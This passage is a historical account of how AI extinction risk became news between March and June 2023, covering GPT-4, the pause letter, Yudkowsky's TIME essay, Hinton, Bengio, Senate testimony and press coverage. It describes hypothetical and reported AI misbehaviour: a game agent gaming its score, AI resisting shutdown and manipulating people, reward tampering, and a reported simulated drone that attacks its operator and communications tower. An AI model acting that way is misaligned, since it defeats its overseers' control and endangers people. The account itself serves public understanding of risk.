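# How AI extinction risk became front-page news, March to June 2023

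## GPT-4, the pause letter and the TIME article, March and April 2023

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A small group of researchers had argued since the early 2000s that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses such a risk. Between March and June 2023, their claim reached front pages, parliaments and opinion polls. The change began with the release of the AI system GPT-4. About two weeks later, an open letter called on AI companies to stop training more powerful systems, and TIME magazine published an article whose author thought the letter far too mild.

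The case for worry starts from alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Engineers often train a system to maximise a score, and the system may find a way of doing so that nobody wanted. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the example of a program that plays a racing game for points and drives in circles collecting coins, never finishing the course. This is harmless in a game, but it could be dangerous in a system that plans, persuades and invents better than people do. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more resources, so a system like this with a slightly wrong goal would tend to resist being shut down and to take things that people need. People would be unable to stop it, for much the same reason that a weak chess player cannot beat a strong one. Critics dispute nearly every step of this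 argument, above all whether anyone could build such a system soon and whether it would have goals in this sense.

The argument rarely made news before 2023. One exception was in January 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial.

### GPT-4 and the "Sparks" paper

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained to predict text and used for chat, writing and code. Unlike its predecessor, GPT-3.5, it could take images as input as well as text.

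OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on exams written for people. On a simulated bar exam for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 90th and the 10th percentile of test takers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right and GPT-3.5 got 70.0%. In Advanced Placement calculus, a university-level exam for American school pupils, GPT-4 got a 4 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 got a 1. But both models got a 2 in Advanced Placement English literature and ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 still made up facts and made reasoning errors.

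Martinez noted in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that the bar exam result was the most widely publicized, but thought the reported percentile was too high. Among people who sat the exam in July, GPT-4 would have ranked at the 68th percentile. On the written parts, it would have ranked at only the 15th percentile among qualified attorneys, according to the summary of Martinez's work in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025). The correction mostly concerns the group OpenAI compared GPT-4 with. GPT-4 still scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, and the size of that gain is what alarmed people.

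OpenAI disclosed very little about how it had built GPT-4. Citing competition and safety, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute (the total computation used in training). It reported that it had accurately forecast some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs, but conceded that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict".

On 22 March fourteen researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, posted a long paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The team had access to an early, text-only version of GPT-4 and concluded that one could reasonably view it as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

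"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" relied mostly on a large collection of examples. Because GPT-4 might have seen the answers to standard tests in training, the researchers made up unusual tasks. They asked it to draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams, to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It produced a recognisable unicorn, a rhyming proof and a workable way to stack the objects. The researchers also found that it failed at simple arithmetic and at tasks that need planning ahead. They called their approach subjective and informal, and outsiders could not repeat the tests because OpenAI had not released that version of the model. The paper is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 had a broad range of abilities, but much weaker evidence of artificial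 general intelligence.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, later asked Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed goals of its own and was acting on them. Struckman and Kupiec quote Bubeck's answer as "We have no idea."

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter for short, cites the OpenAI report and the "Sparks" paper in a footnote as evidence that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks".

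The institute then asked whether humanity should let machines swamp public information with "propaganda and untruth" and take over every job, even the fulfilling ones. It also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us." It argued that unelected technology executives must not make these decisions.

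The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the labs could not agree on one quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute cited human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos as examples of work that society had already halted.

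The letter also contains a list of policies to develop alongside the pause:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

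Most of this is ordinary regulation, and a reader could support all of it without expecting any catastrophe.

The pause letter does not contain the word "extinction", and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes and in the names of some signatories' employers. Its strongest warnings are about loss of control and replacement by "nonhuman minds", though later retellings often describe it as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

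The letter is dated 22 March but reached the press about a week later. A TIME article of 29 March describes it as "published today", and at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), on 30 March, Jean-Pierre spoke of a letter "released yesterday". The release came sooner than planned because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended.

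Institute staff had written the letter in consultation with Russell, the heads of several AI organisations and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Russell and Bengio signed it, as did Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from Google's AI lab DeepMind and nobody from OpenAI.

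Some of the signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, as PC Gamer noted in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute blamed malicious entries made during the early leak and began to verify signatures.

Counts of the pause letter's signatures differ widely. Business Insider's first reports gave 1,125. On 31 March Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, gave more than 1,800, and the same day Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, gave over 30,000. The institute's printed copy of 5 May has 27,565, and later that month Struckman and Kupiec gave over 50,000. The low figures probably count checked names and the high ones every name submitted, but none of these sources explains the difference.

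### Why people signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, wanted to know whether the experts who signed first believed what the letter implied. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke in person with 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter suggest. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

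They signed the letter mainly to draw attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted the public to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

When asked, they said they worried about false information, emotional attachment to chatbots, fraud with cloned voices, job losses, low pay for content moderators and the concentration of power in a few companies. A few did hold the stronger view. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind is reason enough not to build powerful AI.

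The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot establish how common each view was among the signatories. It is enough to show that signing the pause letter is poor evidence that someone feared extinction from AI.

### Critics and replies

The sharpest attack came from people whose work the institute had cited. The first entry in the letter's footnotes is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a response on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, but wrote that these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

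Their objection was about responsibility as much as priorities. They argued that the phrase "powerful digital minds" treats the machine as the thing that acts, when harm follows from what companies choose to build and deploy. "Accountability properly lies not with the artefacts but with their builders," they wrote, as BusinessWorld reported. In a summary published by DAIR, Gebru's research institute, as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters, in a story carried by Pakistan Today, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another cited researcher, agreed with parts of the letter but objected to the use of her work, in which she had argued that AI already in use poses serious risks.

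The Future of Life Institute replied that it did care about the harm AI already does. It named discrimination, misinformation and effects on labour, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. "These are not mutually exclusive challenges," it wrote. The reply is partly fair, since two of the letter's four questions concern propaganda and jobs. But the words "bias" and "discrimination" are not in the letter. They are in the FAQ and the newsletter, both dated 31 March, when the criticism was already public. The same dispute resumed in June on a larger scale.

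Mitchell also complained that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute proposed measuring this by training compute, which it said most researchers consider a good proxy for a system's power. It suggested that a pause could cover all training runs above some threshold, but did not name a number. Outsiders could not have worked one out from GPT-4, because OpenAI had kept its training compute secret. The proposal was therefore workable in principle, but only if OpenAI or a government with power over it supplied that figure.

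Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related complaint at an MIT event in mid-April, saying the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that it would not do so "for some time". The compute threshold partly addresses his complaint, but it leaves open whether the danger arises when a large model is trained or when it is released and connected to other software.

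Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters in early April that he did not think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges". The institute had already addressed a similar worry in its FAQ, arguing that only a handful of organisations could train such systems and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It also cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in California had agreed on safety rules. The biologists had much less money at stake than the AI companies did. The institute also had no solution if a country or company refused to pause, beyond hoping that governments would act. Pollsters soon asked the public about a pause, but no major lab adopted one.

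### Musk's part

Musk's signature drew much of the letter's coverage and criticism. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018 on bad terms. His foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer. Reuters first described the foundation as the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major" donor.

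Some readers concluded that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor. Tegmark called the idea "quite hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no role in drafting the letter, BusinessWorld reported. The suspicion looked more plausible in mid-April, when newspapers reported that Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, thirteen days before the date on the letter.

Musk described his plans in an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News broadcast on 17 and 18 April. He said that AI had the potential to destroy civilisation, and that even a small probability of that was not trivial. He wanted government oversight of AI, but he also wanted to build a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT". He argued that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would probably not annihilate humans, because humans are an interesting part of it. One of the best-known signatories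 was therefore preparing to join the AI race he had signed a letter against. This does not show that Musk shaped the letter, and Bengio and Russell had no such company to protect.

### Yudkowsky in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley who had written about AI risk for more than twenty years, did not sign the pause letter. In a TIME article on 29 March, he called the six-month pause an improvement "on the margin" but explained why he thought it hopelessly inadequate.

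Yudkowsky argued that the critical point is when AI becomes smarter than people, and that a lab might pass it without noticing. He wrote that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, and that without that care it could kill people without hating them, because "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". Humanity would lose the conflict, like "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". He thought that confining the system to computers would not help for long, because laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. He concluded that under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

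Engineers normally learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argued that nobody would survive a failure of alignment, so it had to work on the first critical attempt. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its current abilities, and he thought that solving safety could take at least half as long. OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI do the alignment research, which he considered reason enough to panic. He wrote that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe, but each believed the others would carry on without them. He concluded that someone outside the industry had to stop all of them at once.

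So he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train AI, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Diplomats should make explicit that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

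Many readers took this as a call for violence, and some as a call for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. Yudkowsky answered both charges in notes of 30 and 31 March. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, that he had merely been open about what his plan could require, and that lawful force under a treaty differs from what people ordinarily mean by violence. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant a conventional strike on a data centre, carried out even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and the published text supports him on this point. He conceded to his critics that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that an alliance striking an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, but did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

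People who already worried about AI were divided too. On a forum of the effective altruism movement, which had long funded work on the subject, responses to *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* ranged from praise for Yudkowsky's honesty to fear that he would discredit everyone else concerned about AI. One participant sent the article to four friends outside the field. One friend, deferring to the experts, thought it sensible to slow AI development drastically, and another favoured safeguards but found the article overwrought. Another participant traced the dispute to different estimates of the chance of doom. Accepting a greater risk of nuclear war makes sense for someone who puts that chance above 99%, but the plan is "absolutely insane" for someone who, like this commenter, puts it below 20%. Yudkowsky's policy depends on his near-certainty of doom, which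 he asserts in the article more than he argues for it.

The day after TIME published the article, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked at the White House whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from October 2022, and to "a comprehensive process" under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and other reporters laughed. Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" and she repeated that there was a process.

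Yudkowsky made the same case at much greater length on podcasts, including Bankless in February, Lex Fridman's on 30 March and Dwarkesh Patel's in April. Later in April he gave a six-minute talk at the TED conference in Vancouver, which had invited him only a few days before. He told the audience that he had no realistic plan, and again called for an international ban on large training runs.

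## Warnings by scientists and company heads, up to the statement of 30 May 2023

Yudkowsky warned from outside the AI industry. By the end of May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies and two of the field's most honoured scientists had signed a public warning about extinction. Two articles preceded it in April, one by an investor and one by the president of the institute that published the pause letter.

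On 13 April the Financial Times published an essay by Ian Hogarth, who had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Today in the Markets reposted it as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a form of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It would learn and develop on its own and could transform the world around it. Hogarth complained that a few private companies were racing to build it with no plan for doing so safely, and that nobody else had a say. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown about a hundred-million-fold in ten years, but in 2021 he and a co-author had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main labs. He suggested confining the work to a single, highly secure facility, which governments might run jointly, as they run CERN, the European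 particle physics laboratory. He thought governments would probably act only after a catastrophe.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME on 25 April, Tegmark (2023) compared superintelligence to an asteroid that everyone finds some reason to ignore. His argument starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's point that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Tegmark thought each round might take weeks or hours instead of years if no human was involved. He argued that people would then die out for the same reason as the West African black rhino. Humans were smarter than the rhino and had other uses for its habitat and horns, though they did not hate it.

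Tegmark also wrote that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. This overstates the evidence. AI Impacts, which ran the survey he cited, had asked about an "extremely bad" outcome, with extinction as an example, and only about one in six of the researchers it contacted had replied.

### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who was 75, had left Google and that a part of him regretted his life's work. Systems like GPT-4 are neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples. Hinton had worked on neural networks since 1972, when few researchers believed in the idea. In 2012 he and two students built one that could recognise everyday objects in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun.

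For most of that time, Hinton thought the brain was better than any machine, and that machines would improve as engineers made them more like it. He changed his mind during February 2023, in what he called a "slow eureka moment", according to TIME's profile *Geoffrey Hinton*. He now suspected that digital intelligence might already be the better kind but had not yet reached the brain's scale. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he told CBS News in March that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, and when CBS asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable".

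His main reason was that copies of a neural network can share what they learn. A network stores its learning in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Engineers can run many copies with the same weights, give each one different material to learn from, and merge the results. Hinton told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that it was like having 10,000 people who all know at once whatever one of them finds out. Brains cannot do this, so someone who has learned quantum mechanics must pass it on in words. Hinton called that "a long, painful process" at a conference two days after the Times article, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

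The comparison fits how a model is trained better than how it is used. Companies already trained large models in roughly this way, on many processors at once, but ChatGPT did not update itself after each conversation.

Hinton also pointed out that large language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. This is weaker evidence, since the models read vastly more than anyone could. A week earlier, Tegmark had used a similar comparison to make nearly the opposite point, saying that Einstein's brain did better physics than GPT-4 after learning from much less data. Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 reasoned less well than people and that, as far as he could tell, chatbots were not yet more intelligent than humans.

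Hinton worried that somebody would let AI systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards a goal that people have given them. Such a system would soon seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. Brown quotes him as saying that systems much smarter than humans would be very good at manipulating people and would not need to act on the world directly, because "they can certainly get us to pull levers."

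Hinton denied on Twitter the same day that his resignation was a protest against Google, as some readers had taken it to be. He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly" (both quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He told the BBC that his age had also played a part, and that his praise of Google would be more credible now that he did not work there. In the Times interview, however, he said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology only until the previous year, when competition with Microsoft drew it into a race to release chatbots.

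Hinton had not signed the pause letter, and he still did not support it after leaving Google. On 5 May he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), though he thought AI posed an existential risk that was close enough to need a great deal of work immediately. He told the BBC that China would get a big lead if American companies stopped. He also expected AI to bring more benefits than risks in the short term, such as in medicine. These views are hard to reconcile with his remark to the Times that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He admitted that he had no solution, whereas with climate change, he told Reuters, people at least know that they have to stop burning carbon.

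### Bengio changes his mind

Bengio signed the pause letter and said at a press conference on its release that six months would not be enough. In a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but AI progress had sped up unexpectedly and machines could now pass for people in conversation. He worried mainly that people would use such machines to spread political disinformation or concentrate power in a few hands. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which puts great weight on the far future, because he considered the harm to people alive today much more tangible.

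By 22 May he had turned to loss of control. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. No such system existed yet, he wrote. His argument that one could exist goes as follows:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. To deny this, one would need either something supernatural in the brain or a reason why thought cannot run on other hardware.
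2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally end up smarter, because it can copy itself, pool what its copies learn and read the whole internet. (This is Hinton's argument, with memory and bandwidth added.)
3. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own.
4. Such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harm to humanity.
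5. Nobody knows how to give a system goals that reliably guarantee this. So once people know how to build superintelligence, somebody could build a rogue one.

The fourth step follows almost directly from the definition, as Bengio acknowledged, so most of the disagreement is about the second and fifth. He gave no probability, and he raised the objection that what could happen need not happen. He replied that even a slight mismatch between human goals and the system's might do great damage when the system is so much more powerful, and that people should be cautious until they know more.

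He then described how somebody might build one. The simplest case is a person who wants to kill a great many people and knows how. A nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise and destroys one city or region, but software might become cheap and easy to copy. Users had got round ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months, which made Bengio doubt that safeguards would hold.

The other cases do not require malice. An army or a company might give its AI more autonomy in order to beat a rival, and the AI might then choose a destructive subgoal. For example, an AI asked to fix climate change might design a virus that kills much of the human population, because humans are the main obstacle. An AI might also learn to cheat by giving itself reward directly, which Bengio compared to a laboratory animal pressing a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of its brain until it starves. Such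 an AI might put reward above everything its makers wanted, including any rule against harming people.

Bengio's most familiar example of misalignment was the corporation. Society wants companies to provide useful things, but it can only tell them to maximise profit within the law, and companies find loopholes, pollute and lobby to change the rules. The comparison makes misalignment easy to picture, but governments have often restrained companies, and Bengio worried about AI systems that might outwit any government.

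Bengio thought the safest AI would have no agency and would only answer questions, without acting in the world. He also wanted governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons and, for now, to forbid AI systems from pursuing real-world goals, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In August, he wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the possible misuse of his research, and that he had paid too little attention to losing control of AI smarter than people. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio (2023) denied having told anyone that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a claim made in a BBC headline of 31 May.

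### Altman before the Senate

Altman testified on 16 May before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses what rules they would make if they assumed that some people in AI might, deliberately or not, use it to kill everyone. Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts to audit models against those standards. Marcus proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs before any wide release, an agency that could recall products already in use, and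 money for safety research. Montgomery preferred what IBM called precision regulation, in which Congress would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the risk to people was greatest. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, Altman and Marcus said yes and Montgomery said no.

The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have had job losses in mind, which were Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs, but Marcus later told the senators that he doubted this was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant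 harm to the world, which he thought could happen in many ways. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said, which Roose (2023) quoted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

He did not mention extinction in that answer, though earlier in the year he had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Extinction came up mainly in these two exchanges, and the senators spent far more time on elections, jobs, copyright and legal liability.

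### "Governance of superintelligence" and the tour

OpenAI was more direct in a blog post on 22 May, the day of Bengio's essay. In "Governance of superintelligence", Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI systems might conceivably "exceed expert skill level in most domains" within ten years. They asked the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how much the most capable systems improved each year, and called for more research on making superintelligence safe. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety repeated the ten-year forecast in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*.

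Their best-known proposal was an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies released them. Below the threshold, companies and open-source developers could work without licences or audits. The three wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say.

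They did not say where the threshold should lie, and the Future of Life Institute had left the same gap in its proposal for a pause. Hinton had raised another difficulty three weeks earlier, when he told The New York Times that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could know whether a company or country was working on AI in secret. The three partly addressed this in the OpenAI post by suggesting that inspectors could track computing power and electricity use. This would work best while training a leading model still took a large data centre. The three opposed stopping development altogether, because they expected superintelligence to bring great benefits and thought that preventing it would take something like global surveillance, which might fail anyway.

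Altman was by then on a tour of several continents, meeting political leaders, developers and users. He thought the European Union's draft AI Act went too far, and on 24 May he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with it but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later, after criticism from European officials, he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

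The threat came eight days after he had asked the Senate for regulation. He had asked for licences for future systems above a threshold, while the draft Act would have put duties on products that OpenAI was already selling, so the two positions were not quite contradictory. Critics of the companies soon emphasised the contrast between them.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, based in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

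David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence, which he thought would draw broader agreement than a longer letter. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that experts who disagreed about the exact dangers, or about what to do, could still sign it. He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. A short preamble said that many people found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks, and that the center also wanted them to see how many others shared those concerns. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private.

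The center first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then spread to the main AI companies. Staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which kept out the kind of fake names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of its release. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever, Russell, Russell's textbook co-author Peter Norvig, and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions AI professors from Chinese universities and experts on pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Signatories from outside science included the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the singer Grimes.

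None of Meta's leaders signed, including LeCun, who had mocked the pause letter on Twitter and called people with such worries "doomers", according to Hogarth's essay. The three Turing Award winners may have disagreed less about the pace of AI than about its danger. Bengio told the Senate in July that all three had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level, which researchers had once put decades or centuries away (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

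The extinction statement and the pause letter share some signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, but little else. The extinction statement names one danger, extinction, which the pause letter never mentions by name, and gives no probability, date or mechanism. The Future of Life Institute had demanded a pause and new laws, but the Center for AI Safety asked only that reducing the risk be a global priority. Altman could therefore sign without changing anything at OpenAI, and Hinton could sign even though he still thought a pause unrealistic.

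A signature on the extinction statement is also much better evidence of the signer's beliefs than one on the pause letter, because nobody could sign the statement in good faith without taking the possibility of extinction seriously.

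## How the press covered extinction risk, and the objections of June 2023

By the time the extinction statement came out, news sites were publishing several times as much about AI as they had a year earlier. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 on 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to 842 afterwards.

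### What the coverage was about

Software sorted the words in 49,120 sentences about AI by the kind of situation they describe, such as a theft or a warning. The share of "warning" language tripled after ChatGPT's release, though from a very low level. The share of articles with at least one danger-related term rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

The software could not distinguish sentences that presented AI as the threat from those that presented it as the remedy, so two annotators read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In the rest, AI helped against some danger or had no clear role.

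Much of this increase came from specific misuses of AI, such as fraud and abuse. Sentences about unspecified threats also roughly doubled. But the share of articles that mentioned AGI stayed at about 1.9%, with 15 articles before the release and 100 after it. People came across AGI more often mainly because there was much more news about AI.

The study cannot show how the pause letter or Hinton's resignation affected coverage, because it compares one half-year with another, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 could also have affected coverage in the second. It ends the day after the extinction statement and leaves out The New York Times and The Washington Post, which charge for access. It also relies on Google searches, which may favour recent pages and so exaggerate the growth.

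Existential risk was a fairly minor theme in news coverage over a longer period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to list the AI harms described in English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The model extracted 47,731 harms from 16,312 articles. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. However, the count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted.

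### The front pages and the drone

Guernsey Press' *What the papers say* (2023) reports that the main stories on British front pages on 31 May were the extinction statement and a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. The Times, the Daily Mail and the i led on AI. The Times's headline was "AI pioneers fear extinction", and Socialist Standard's *Cooking the Books 1* complains that the 22-word statement does not say this. The complaint is a little unfair, since nobody would ask the world to reduce a risk they thought did not exist.

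The Daily Mail went further, printing "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'" under the headline of Allen's article, *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’*. The signatories had put AI on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, without saying that the two dangers were equally large. But the Center for AI Safety had encouraged the comparison by describing the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release.

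Newspapers also had to choose whom to credit with the warning. The center's headline credited "Top AI Scientists", but Allen and Roose both opened their stories with "industry leaders", a wording that made it easier to suspect a commercial motive.

Some critics thought serious publications had lowered their standards well before this. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accuses The New York Times and TIME of "populist scaremongering" for publishing essays such as Yudkowsky's, and describes these as pieces one would expect to find only in tabloids.

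A story that spread on 1 and 2 June gave such critics a better example. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said the drone killed its human operator when the operator refused permission to strike. After it was trained not to do that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News sites around the world reported this as a test that had taken place.

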